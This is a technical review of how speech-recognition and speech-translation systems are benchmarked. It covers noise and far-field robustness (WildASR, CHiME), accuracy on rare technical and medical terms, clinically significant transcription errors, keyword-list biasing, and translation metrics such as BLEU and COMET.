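In March 2026, researchers at Boson AI introduced WildASR, a benchmark for voice agents, which are programs that act on spoken requests. The benchmark covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and separates problems by where people speak, who is speaking and what they say. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test seven systems: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1.

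For the first of these, the researchers took recordings of read sentences and of conversations and altered them in five ways:

- **Reverberation:** simulated rooms with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds.
- **Far-field:** one simulated room, with the microphone 4, 8 or 16 meters from the speaker.
- **Phone codec:** compression for older mobile calls (GSM) or for landline and internet calls (G.711).
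- **Noise gaps:** three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds.
- **Clipping:** flattening the top 40% of amplitude values.

The table gives average error rates for the seven systems in percent, counting words for English and characters for the other languages.

| Condition | English, read | English, conversation | Chinese, conversation | Japanese, conversation | Korean, conversation |
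|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1 | 19.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 31.9 | 25.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| Far-field | 15.8 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 33.7 | 40.1 |
| Phone (G.711) | 10.4 | 20.5 | 16.9 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Phone (GSM) | 5.2 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 47.6 |
| Noise gaps | 6.7 | 87.6 | 24.9 | 138.7 | 140.5 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 46.6 |

In English, undistorted conversation had a higher error rate than read speech with any of the five distortions. A noise test that uses only read sentences can therefore miss conversational speech, a larger source of errors than the noise.

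The noise gaps, which don't cover any words, had the most uneven effect. They raised the error rate by less than 3 points on read English, 10 points on Chinese conversation, 68 points on English conversation, and about 120 points on Japanese and Korean conversation. The 120-point rise must include many inserted words.

These averages also hide large differences between systems. On far-field read English, Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 6.5%. Without Nova 2, the average for that condition would fall from 15.8% to about 6.6%, and the average for clipping from 15.6% to about 8%. Most of the measured effect of distance comes from this one product, but a buyer could conclude from the table that distance is a serious problem for English recognizers in general.

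Although WildASR emphasizes real-world conditions, none of its five distortions adds continuous background noise to the speech at a set SNR, so it can't replace a test like the one with pub noise.

#### Speakers and what they say

The tests of different speakers cover only English and Chinese. In English, all seven systems had error rates below 3% for older adults and below 7% for accented speech, but between 18% and 29% for children. In Chinese, Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error rate for every group: 7.5% for accents, 18.6% for older adults and 23.4% for children. The other six systems had error rates between 34% and 65%. Tay and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio's training data covered Chinese more broadly.

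The gap between the two languages is harder to interpret because differences between the recordings could explain much of it. The older English speakers are anyone aged 50 or over, while the Chinese recordings are conversations among very elderly people. The accented English set includes Canadian and Australian speakers, whom most recognizers handle well.

The third part of WildASR tests utterances of fewer than six words, recordings cut off in mid-sentence, and speech that mixes English with another language. Short English utterances produced error rates of 39% to 74%, partly because a language model sometimes generates a reply to the speaker instead of a transcript. Given a recording of the word "yeah", one system produced a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio. That adds as many errors as transcribing 16 one-word clips incorrectly, so a few such outputs can account for most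 of the error rate.

People had little trouble with the same material. Human annotators who transcribed samples of it had an average error rate of 4.7%.

#### Tools for deciding where to use a system

Tay and colleagues propose three analyses that a company can run on a system of its choice. One measures how much distortion makes results unreliable. The tester increases an effect such as reverberation step by step and, at each step, finds the error rate that 90% of clips stay below. In a test of Qwen2-Audio, this error rate rose faster than the average error rate because a growing minority of clips failed badly. The point where it begins to rise more steeply, which they call the P90 elbow, can serve as a limit. Beyond it, a voice agent might ask the user to repeat a request instead of acting on the transcript.

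The elbow shows where the curve changes, not whether the error rate is acceptable. A system that fails on many clips even in quiet rooms might have no elbow, so the tester also needs to look at the errors themselves.

In another analysis, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same transcription request to measure how much the wording matters. Error rates varied very little in English, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, but for speech from Chinese children the standard deviation was 46 points. A buyer who tested only one prompt on the children's speech would have learned almost nothing about the model's accuracy.

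The remaining tool is the hallucination error rate, which estimates how often a transcript departs from the meaning of the speech. Nova 2 got about 34% of words and characters wrong when transcribing mixed Chinese and English, but its hallucination error rate was 68%. Small errors can matter a great deal when an agent relies on the transcript, as when "no I can" becomes "no I can't".

Licensing restrictions have so far limited the public release of Boson AI's *WildASR* (2026) to seven sets of English recordings, about 30 hours in all. They cover the five distortions, the unaltered versions and accented speech. A company can rerun those tests on newer systems, but not the tests of children's speech, short utterances or other languages.

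### Distant microphones in 2026

Saini and colleagues report more recent results for speech from across a room. Fifteen people, 13 of them non-native speakers of English, read sentences in a chamber built to absorb all echo. The researchers then simulated how these recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms, at an average distance of 4 meters from the microphone, with added noise from elsewhere in the room. The table gives WER in percent for the 15 leading systems they tested.

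| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo or noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| In a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

The systems' error rates differed by at most 1.6 points on close speech, but by nearly 30 points in the noisiest condition. Compressed versions of larger models did about as well as the others on close speech but lost the most accuracy in noise. The smallest Whisper models had error rates above 100%, mostly because they repeated phrases and invented sentences. Error rates rose by another 1 to 3 points on average when the speaker moved around.

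The researchers' claim that each condition changes a single acoustic factor is probably too strong. They sort the recordings by SNR after simulating the room, and a more distant speaker's voice is fainter at the microphone. The noisiest group therefore probably contains more distant speakers, and more echo, than the quietest one. The table is still a good guide to how quickly accuracy falls in difficult rooms, but not all of the fall comes from noise.

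#### Dinner parties and meetings

The CHiME challenges use recordings of people talking in real rooms. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews the seventh and eighth rounds, in which teams had to transcribe four kinds of conversation with a single system. In CHiME-6, four friends cook and eat dinner while moving between rooms. DiPCo has dinner parties in one room, Mixer 6 has two-person interviews, and NOTSOFAR-1 has short office meetings of four to eight people. At least two people talk at once for 27% of the CHiME-6 test recordings, compared with 14% of Mixer 6.

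Even the best systems had error rates above 30% on CHiME-6, although nearly every team combined several recognizers. These rates aren't directly comparable with an ordinary WER, because a correctly recognized word still counts as an error if the system assigns it to the wrong person or places it more than five seconds from its correct time.

All the teams used a statistical method to separate the voices before transcribing them, and newer neural separation brought only small gains. One team found that a neural separator that worked on whole stretches of conversation often confused the speakers when they took quick turns in loud noise. In another experiment, using a large language model to choose among possible transcripts helped very little, and better guesses about likely wording don't settle whose words to write down when several people speak at once.

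Microphone position also matters. For the same utterance in Mixer 6, the best and worst microphones differed by about 10 dB in how cleanly they captured the voice. Using real recordings can also introduce errors that simulated mixtures avoid. In the original CHiME-6 challenge, the organizers accidentally scored the first minute of each session, which had speech but no reference transcript, so every correctly recognized word in it counted as an insertion.

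*WearVox* (Lin et al.) tested voice assistants for wearable devices. Most real-time models succeeded on only 29% to 59% of tasks and did much worse in outdoor noise. Models that received sound from several microphones handled noise better and were better at telling the wearer's requests from other speech. These percentages measure completed tasks, so they can't be used as error rates.

Some research on noisy speech aims to help listeners directly. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026) describes a challenge to make conversation in a simulated cafeteria clearer for people with hearing loss. The evaluation used listening tests and measures of sound quality. A system that makes speech more pleasant or easier for a person to follow won't necessarily improve a transcript.

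### Whether simulated noise predicts real noise

The evidence is best for simulated rooms. Saini and colleagues measured 44 impulse responses in an office, with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels, then simulated the same positions. Word error rates from the measured and simulated versions differed by 1.7 points on average, compared with an overall rate of almost 30%, but the difference reached 12.7 points for some fragile models. Error rates were 1.3 points higher on average in the measured rooms, with a margin of error that excludes zero, although the researchers describe the differences as roughly balanced around zero.

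This comparison covers one office, and both versions used the same speech from the echo-free chamber. It tests the room simulation but does not test noise or live conversation. Seven of the eight researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator.

Speech Robust Bench includes both simulated noise and real recordings from distant microphones, so the two can be roughly compared. The nine models in the table above rank in nearly the same order on both. Whisper Large and Whisper Medium take the first two places in each, the Parakeet and Canary models take the next three, and the other four follow in almost the same order. But simulated noise doesn't reliably separate the Parakeet and Canary models, and it greatly understates the loss of accuracy in real recordings. Whisper Large has a weighted rise of 3.1 in simulated noise and 40.9 with real distant microphones. The real recordings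 also contain conversation, echo and people interrupting each other, so background noise accounts for only part of that difference. A simulated test can rule out fragile models, but its error rates don't predict those in a real meeting.

Katkov and colleagues compared artificial distortions, such as white noise and pitch changes, with noise recorded in offices, cafés and traffic. They tested several recognizers on English, Italian and German speech from Common Voice. Larger models were generally more robust, but changes in timing and pitch still affected them. Results were more stable in Italian and German than in English, possibly because their spelling follows pronunciation more closely.

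The tests used real noise, but the speakers had not been talking over it. Volunteers recorded the Common Voice sentences on their own equipment, often with some noise in the background. If a recording already has an SNR of 20 dB and the tester adds an equal amount of noise, the actual SNR is 17 dB, not the labeled 20 dB.

People raise their voices, slow down and stretch their vowels in noisy places, a change researchers call the Lombard effect. A mixture at 0 dB combines the noise of a loud pub with the voice of someone reading in a quiet room. A customer in a real pub would speak up, so the real SNR could be higher than the tester assumed, which would make recognition easier. But the raised voice might be unlike most of the model's training data, which would make recognition harder. Adding noise to speech recorded in a quiet room can't show which effect is larger. The CHiME dinner party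 recordings include both effects, because the guests were talking over real cooking and conversation.

Tests that simulate the voice itself can greatly underestimate errors on real speech. Tay and colleagues generated synthetic children's speech from the transcripts of real recordings. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

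The recordings that testers start with could also bias a robustness score in either direction. Speech Robust Bench is built partly on LibriSpeech, and Lebryk and colleagues found that added noise doesn't remove benchmark optimization from every model. A model that keeps its benchmark-specific behavior in noise looks more accurate than it is, while a model that stops looks more fragile than it is, because it loses an advantage that it never had on other recordings.

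Saini and colleagues avoid this problem by using newly recorded speech and keeping the test audio private. Their leaderboard therefore excludes commercial services that run only on the provider's own computers.

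## Testing on technical language

A model can get words wrong in a clear recording if those words were rare in its training data. Drug names, part numbers and legal terms are a small share of what people say at work, but they often carry the information a reader of the transcript needs. WER is a poor measure of how well a model transcribes them.

### Why models get rare terms wrong

A large training set contains "the" millions of times, but it may contain a specialist term only a few times or not at all.

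The model can still write a word it has never seen by assembling it from smaller pieces, called tokens, but its training included few examples of those tokens in that order. Each extra token is also another chance for a mistake, and Raissi and colleagues counted 1.1 tokens per word in audiobook sentences and 1.6 in sentences from the medical literature.

Because the decoder tends to output likely words, as in the sea monkeys example, it can also replace a rare term with a common word that sounds similar. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded three researchers with Australian, Indian and Chinese accents discussing papers on language technology. The smallest Whisper model turned "n grams" (short sequences of words) into "enzymes", "parser" into "person" and "stemmers" into "standard". The replacements are all real words, so a spell checker would not flag them.

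Jin and colleagues also compared the model's errors on a list of technical terms with its errors on grammatical words such as "a" and "can". They report error rates of 45.8% for the terms and 7.6% for the grammatical words. These figures average the rates for individual words, so a term that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs ten times. If every occurrence counts equally, the error rates are 30% for the terms (35 of 117) and 6% for the grammatical words (62 of 966). The model was still almost five times as likely to get a term wrong, but it made more errors in total on the grammatical words. A developer who wants a lower WER could therefore gain more by working on the grammatical words.

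Further training on the same kind of speech lowered Whisper Large's WER on the research discussions from 15.4% to 4.9%, whereas training on read English in many accents had raised it slightly. But the dataset has only 3.9 hours of speech from three people, so the model had probably already trained on the voices in the test. The improvement could come from learning the voices and the transcription style as well as the terms.

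### Measuring accuracy on terms

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 words, 20 of which are technical terms. System A makes 50 errors, none of them on the terms. System B makes 40 errors, 15 of them on the terms.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 5% | 4% |
| Terms transcribed correctly | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

B has the better WER, but its transcript is nearly useless to anyone who needs the terms. Getting every term wrong would add only 2 points to a system's WER, because the terms are 2% of the words. That share is realistic, since *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) found that medical terms make up 2.7% of the words in PriMock57, a set of 57 mock doctor-patient consultations.

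Several measures look at the terms separately. Term recall is the share of spoken terms that the system gets right:

term recall = terms transcribed correctly / terms in the reference

In the example, A has a recall of 100% and B of 25%. Recall ignores terms that the system writes when nobody said them, so testers also calculate precision:

term precision = terms transcribed correctly / terms in the system's output

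The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The error rate on listed words applies the WER formula only to words on a chosen list. It counts both listed words that the system misses and listed words that it wrongly inserts. Entity match is the share of values, such as phone numbers or dates, that the transcript reproduces exactly. A phone number with one wrong digit counts as a miss.

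Behling treats each term of more than one word as a single unit. If a system confuses insulin glargine with insulin lispro, which is a different drug, the confusion counts as a complete miss even though the system got one of the two words right.

#### Choosing the list

Many researchers use software to find the medical terms in each transcript, so scores can change if the software changes. Behling instead provides a fixed list of 19,373 entries from Canadian drug databases and US diagnosis codes.

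The disadvantage of the list is that nobody notices errors on terms missing from it. On a set of Indian medical recordings, it covered only 20% of what human annotators had marked as medical. It has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria, but it includes "water" and "pain", which count as medical terms even in small talk. When Behling used software to pick out drugs and diseases instead, the error rates of all four models on these recordings rose by 8 to 10 points, but their ranking stayed the same. Error rates measured on different sets of terms are therefore not comparable, although the ranking of models may depend less on which terms are counted.

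One of the four models, MedASR, was built for doctors' dictation. On the mock consultations, it had a WER of 42.8%, compared with 19.1% for a small Whisper model. On medical terms, MedASR's error rate was 24.5% and the Whisper model's was 23.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Almost all of MedASR's extra errors were on ordinary words. On the Indian recordings, which contain many more drug names, its error rate on medical terms was 18.6%, while every other model's was at least 30%.

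Compressing a model can also increase errors on technical terms more than on other words. On the Indian recordings, a 4-bit version of Moonshine, a small recognizer, had a WER 1.8 points higher than the original and an error rate on medical terms 3.8 points higher. The pattern reversed on the consultations, so the effect may depend on how much jargon the recordings contain.

### Exact values and a language model as judge

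Voice Code Bench, which joined the Open ASR Leaderboard in December 2026, measures entity match, the share of marked values that a model transcribes correctly. Its 300 clips of workplace speech contain 1,482 of these values, such as email addresses, account numbers and commands. Zhong and Bezzam compared two models that each had a WER near 10%. Whisper Large v3 missed 188 values, for an entity match of 87.31%, while Parakeet v3 missed 314, for an entity match of 78.81%.

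A clip contains about five values on average. If errors were spread at random, Whisper would get every value right in about half of the clips and Parakeet in about 30%. Errors probably cluster in the harder clips, so the true shares are likely to be higher.

The benchmark uses a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge whether a spoken value can still be recovered from the transcript, because comparing text character by character would be too strict. For example, when a speaker reads out the command-line option `--dry-run`, a system gets credit whether it writes the symbols or spells out "dash dash dry run". This suits transcripts for people to read, but it is too lenient for a program that passes the text straight to a command line, where the spelled-out version would fail.

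The same fixed version of the judge scores every system, and anyone can repeat the evaluation because the judge's weights and the scoring code are public. This makes the verdicts consistent, but not necessarily correct. The announcement doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people. A few bad verdicts probably couldn't explain a gap of 126 values between two systems, but they might explain a gap of 10. Someone choosing between two close systems could check a sample of the verdicts by hand, especially for values that the systems write in different styles.

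### Results by field

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* reports separate results for several fields, all with African-accented English. The table gives WER in percent for six of its 19 systems.

| System | Read clinical sentences | Clinical conversations | Parliament | Read numbers | Voice commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intron Sahara V2 | 15.2 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 28.5 | 30.8 | 64.4 | 17.5 | 46.7 |
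| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 32.0 | 97.9 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 31.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 20.0 | 18.1 | 31.6 |
| Parakeet v2 | 34.6 | 29.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 32.7 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 42.2 | 30.1 | 18.5 | 20.2 | 27.6 |

The benchmark labels the parliamentary debates "legal" and the last two columns "finance", but neither label fits well. The debates contain no court hearings, and the finance recordings consist of people reading out numbers and commands, such as a request to transfer money. A law firm or an investment bank would learn little from them about how well a model handles its vocabulary.

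The best evidence about vocabulary comes from the clinical sentences read aloud, which belong to a larger collection that also includes general text. All 19 systems had a higher WER on the clinical sentences than on the whole collection, by 2 to 11 points. The recordings come from the same project, so differences in sound are less likely to explain the gap than if the two sets came from unrelated datasets.

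Canary-Qwen's 97.9% on clinical conversations probably has little to do with medical terms, since the model did about as well as Whisper on the read sentences. The conversations are long recordings that the researchers did not cut into shorter pieces, so the model may have failed because of their length.

No general-purpose system in the table is best in every field. Of the five, GPT-4o Transcribe did best on read clinical sentences and numbers but worst on parliament and commands, while Amazon Transcribe did worst on the clinical sentences and best on commands. Sahara V2 leads in every category, but its developer, Intron Health, also created the benchmark and published many of the recordings. Its training on African English is a real advantage for African users, though some of its lead could come from training data that closely resembles the test.

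### Errors that matter to clinicians

Counting mistakes on a list of medical terms still gives every mistake the same weight. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on recordings of one person reading out 100 published surgical case reports. To find out which mistakes could harm a patient, two reviewers looked for clinically significant errors, defined as those that change the meaning in a way a reader might not notice and that could affect the patient's care.

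The table gives each system's median WER, its median error rate on clinical terms, and the share of its transcripts with at least one clinically significant error, all in percent.

| System | WER | Errors on clinical terms | Transcripts with a significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 30 |
| Heidi Health | 5.4 | 5.7 | 54 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3 | 19.4 | 53 |
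| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3 | 13.1 | 48 |
| Tortus | 11.5 | 19.4 | 62 |
| Whisper | 11.7 | 21.5 | 44 |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8 | 10.7 | 68 |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9 | 24.0 | 68 |

Heidi Health's WER was less than half of Whisper's, but the share of its transcripts with a clinically significant error was 10 percentage points higher. With 100 transcripts per system, that difference could be chance, but the lower WER did not bring an obvious gain in safety. Heidi made 1,528 errors, of which 89 were clinically significant, compared with 77 of Whisper's 3,337.

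The error rate on clinical terms is also a poor guide to clinically significant errors. Dragon Medical One, a product for medical dictation, made fewer errors on clinical terms than on ordinary words, but it made 177 clinically significant errors, more than any other system.

Many dangerous errors involve numbers. Test results and other investigations accounted for 30% of the clinically significant errors. One system changed a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, from 0.57 to 9.57, and another turned 50 micrograms of fentanyl into 15 mg. Other errors replace a term with a different valid one, as when "hypothyroidism" becomes "hyperthyroidism". These mistakes are harder to notice than a nonsense word because the text still looks normal. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* describes a similar case, in which "upper right canine"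 became "upper left canine".

When GPT-5 corrected GPT-4o Transcribe's output, it removed 51 of the 89 clinically significant errors and introduced 4 new ones. It worked best when the surrounding text made the intended word clear. For example, it replaced the nonexistent drug "flucocytosine" with flucloxacillin, an antibiotic that fits the infection in the report. But it left "6%" where the speaker had said "60%", because the correct figure couldn't be inferred from the text. The case reports were publicly available, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them in training, which would make its corrections more accurate here than on new notes.

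These results come from one person reading in a quiet room, so O'Kane and colleagues expect more errors in a busy clinic. But when another program turns the transcript into a note for the patient's record, not every transcript error carries over. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that about a fifth did in simulated appointments.

#### Comparing WER with clinicians' ratings

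Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, directly tested the relationship between WER and harm. They gave two eye doctors 298 things patients had said, each with a faulty automatic transcript. The doctors rated the clinical impact of the errors as none, minimal or significant, based on whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition.

WER correlated only weakly with these ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.21 (0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly). The best of 28 automatic measures, a model that checks whether two sentences imply each other, reached a magnitude of 0.42.

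In one conversation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swollen or their throat was closing. The patient said "not throat", but the transcript had "not so". The WER was only 12%, but the doctors rated the impact as significant, because a closing throat is an emergency and the transcript no longer ruled it out. In another conversation, a patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", and the transcript had "it's sitting fine actually". The WER was 33%, but the error had no clinical impact.

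The correlation would probably be higher across a system's whole output, because Ellis and colleagues left out all perfect transcripts, which have a WER of zero and cause no harm. They also added examples with high error rates, so the average WER in the sample was about 50%. The doctors initially agreed with each other on only 79% of the ratings, which limits how well any measure could match them.

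The researchers then built a language-model judge to do the rating. On 50 held-out examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the doctors' final ratings 90% of the time. With the same instructions, agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged across judges from 0.79 for Gemini to 0.14 for a small Llama model. The researchers had tuned the instructions on Gemini, which may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who changes the judge in a test like this, or in Voice Code Bench, needs to check the new one against people.

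### Separating vocabulary from acoustics

Real recordings of doctors differ from audiobooks in sound as well as vocabulary. To vary only the text, Raissi and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, had a synthesizer read audiobook sentences, medical literature and trading card texts in the same voices. The synthetic voices were a close substitute for real readers, at least on audiobook sentences, where error rates on real and synthetic readings differed by no more than 0.3 points with the stronger language models.

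Every model did worse on the medical text, but by different amounts. Two of the recognizers share a design that can output either text or nothing at each step through the audio. One outputs individual speech sounds and uses only the previous sound as context, and its WER rose from 4.9% on audiobooks to about 10% on medical text. The other outputs pieces of words and uses all of its earlier output as context, and its WER rose from 5.0% to between 14% and 16%.

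Both models transcribed the same audio with the help of language models trained on medical text, so the sound can't explain the difference. Raissi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from word patterns each model learned from audiobooks, which are stronger in a model that uses more context. But the models differ in both the size of their pieces and the amount of context they use, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

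Such a test has limits even as a test of vocabulary. Besides using different words, medical sentences are longer and more complex than lines from a novel. The synthesizer works from a written pronunciation of each word, and if that is wrong, the recognizer may be marked down for accurately transcribing the audio. Real doctors also shorten terms, mumble them and pronounce them in several ways. The researchers matched synthetic speech to real speech only on audiobook sentences, so the match may not hold for medical ones. In the earlier WildASR experiment, synthetic children's voices produced far fewer errors than real children's voices did, which is a reason not to treat a synthetic error rate as a forecast of the rate on real speech.

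Developers also use synthetic speech in training. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* describes collecting specialist terms and generating training data for them. A model trained this way might do better on synthetic tests than on real speakers. According to the report, the model had higher entity recall than two competitors in all 15 fields of an internal test. But outsiders can't check that test, and recall doesn't count terms the model wrongly inserts.

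### Supplying a list of expected terms

Many systems accept a list of likely terms, such as the drugs a clinic prescribes. In *Contextual Earnings-22*, Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two common ways to use such a list. Keyword boosting raises the probability of listed terms when they fit the sound. Keyword prompting puts the list in the model's text instructions.

Either method can make a system write a listed term that nobody said. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that researchers have known about this since the earliest work on such lists, and that Google warns customers about it in its documentation. In the instruction-following test described earlier, Qwen3-Omni often inserted names from its prompt that were not in the recording.

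#### Testing with and without the list

In *How to Recognize New Words*, Huber and Waibel (2026) tested five systems with and without a list of the relevant terms, and with up to 250 irrelevant terms in the list. Two systems add a list feature to Whisper. For each token, Method A picks one entry from the list or none. Method B adds each entry to the vocabulary as a single new token. The other three systems use large language models and take the list as a prompt. The table gives the error rate on listed words, in percent, for names, acronyms and specialist terms in companies' financial calls.

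| System | No list | Relevant terms only | Relevant terms and 250 others | 250 irrelevant terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 22.0 |
| Whisper, method B | 18.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 21.6 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 30.8 | 13.1 | 18.4 | 26.3 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 22.6 |

VibeVoice would look best in a test that listed only the relevant terms, but making such a list requires knowing in advance what the speaker will say. With 250 other terms on the list, VibeVoice does worse than both versions of Whisper. Method B has the lowest error rate when the list contains the right terms and the highest when it doesn't, mainly because it inserts listed words that nobody said. Method A is slightly less accurate than Method B when the list contains the right terms, but causes far fewer errors when it doesn't.

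Every clip in this test contained at least one rare term, but many sentences in a real consultation contain none, so the whole list is irrelevant to them.

Huber and Waibel also found that the three language-model systems did better when the right word came near the start of the prompt. They sorted all the lists alphabetically to keep the comparison fair. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by first asking Qwen3-Omni whether each listed word occurred in the clip and removing the words it rejected. With 250 extra terms, this filtering cut VibeVoice's error rate from 16.4% to 12.1%. But it takes a separate query for each listed word on every clip, which could be slow and expensive with a long list.

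#### Side effects on the rest of the transcript

The benchmark by Durmus and colleagues uses 15-second clips from real financial calls. Each clip comes with a list of the names in the clip and a list of all the names in the whole call. The longer list is closer to what a company could provide in practice.

Giving the systems lists raised the F-score of all six, but the WER of some barely changed, and that of OpenAI's Whisper service rose. The examples suggest that the lists caused new errors. Given a list, the service once stopped after the first few words of a clip and once wrote its transcript in Swedish. The free version of Whisper wrote the company name "Sify" over and over. Counting correct names would miss most of these errors, so Durmus and colleagues recommend reporting WER as well.

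The researchers work for Argmax, which entered its own system and tuned it on a separate part of the same dataset. Every clip contains at least one listed name, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often systems insert names into transcripts of speech that has none.

The F-score can rise even when a system makes more harmful errors. Suppose speakers use 100 drug names. Without a list, a system writes 60 of them correctly and inserts 2 wrong ones. With a list, it writes 85 correctly and inserts 25 wrong ones. The F-score rises from 0.74 to 0.81, but the records contain 23 more wrong drug names. A clinic might well prefer the system without the list, so a fair test reports wrong insertions separately.

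Many older tests are also artificial. *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation* (2025) describes a common LibriSpeech setup that treats every word outside the 5,000 most frequent as rare and adds 1,000 randomly chosen words to each list. Random words seldom sound like the word in the recording, but a hospital's list may contain similar-sounding drug names, such as hydralazine and hydroxyzine, that the system has to tell apart.

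#### When context helps little

Giving a model a general description of the subject is easier than giving it a list of terms, but it may not help much. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025) covers finance, medicine, law and technology, and gives models context such as the field, a profile of the speaker or the previous sentence. For a small Whisper model, the gains were negligible. *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) allows a similar comparison on a much larger scale, testing models with and without a rough hint, such as the field or the title of the film under discussion. It includes more than 300,000 terms and names in English and Mandarin.

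*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* likewise found no measurable effect of context on WER in a collection of oral-history interviews. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable comparisons. But names and places make up such a small share of an interview that a list of them could correct many transcription errors without visibly changing WER.

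Even an exact list may fail for words that aren't pronounced the way they look. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports an 82.8% error rate on a set of such words, even with the right words on the list. Storing the system's usual misspelling of each word and replacing it with the correct form cut that rate by roughly half. The replacement would also make errors where a speaker did say the word stored as a misspelling, so a test of this method needs recordings that contain both words.

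## Testing zero-shot speech translation

WER counts every difference from a reference as an error. This works for transcription, because two careful people transcribing the same sentence will write nearly the same words. But two translators of the same sentence may have only half their words in common, so WER would penalize many correct translations. Researchers therefore score translations in other ways.

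### How researchers score translations

BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. For each length n from one to four words, pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score combines the four shares:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output has at least as many words as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

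Suppose the reference is "the patient must take the tablets twice a day". The table shows the scores of two outputs that each differ from the reference by one word.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient must take the pills twice a day | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 59.7 |
| the patient must take the tablets once a day | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 66.1 |

The first output is a good translation and the second halves the dose, but the second scores higher. "Pills" is nearer the middle of the sentence, so it breaks four of the four-word sequences, while "once" breaks only three. Testers usually add up the counts over a whole test set. This evens out such accidents, but a wrong drug name still counts no more than a harmless synonym.

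COMET is a neural network trained to predict the scores that people give translations. The usual version takes the source sentence, the output and a reference translation, and it can learn that "pills" and "tablets" mean much the same thing. Some versions, and a similar metric called MetricX, work without a reference, which most speech datasets lack. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between COMET scores for transcripts of spoken translations and people's ratings of the systems that produced them.

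COMET takes the source sentence as text, so the recording has to be transcribed first. If a speech recognizer does this, the metric can miss the recognizer's mistakes, which are more common in noisy recordings. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams", the recognizer writes "fifty", and the German translation has "fünfzig". The translation matches the transcript, so a metric that relies on that transcript won't detect the error.

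Translations of long recordings are also harder to evaluate. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of an annual speech translation competition, notes that most evaluations assume correct sentence boundaries. In practice, software has to divide the recording into sentences, and text metrics become less reliable when it makes mistakes. The track invites metrics that score a translation against either the recording or an automatic transcript, and compares their scores with human scores.

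#### Human ratings

People can judge meaning directly, but their ratings are slow to collect. In *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), five native speakers of languages other than English rated translations to and from English. They scored three systems' output for 60 sentences in each of eight translation directions and marked the type of each error. Wrong terminology made up 11% to 14% of the errors, second only to mistranslation.

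The researchers also used the human ratings to check two automatic metrics, xCOMET (a version of COMET) and MetricX, both run without reference translations. Across all translations, the correlation with the human scores was 0.46 for xCOMET and 0.57 for MetricX. When the researchers compared the three translations of each sentence, the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.13, so these metrics are poor at picking the best translation of a given sentence. A metric can get a higher correlation across all translations just by giving low scores to hard sentences.

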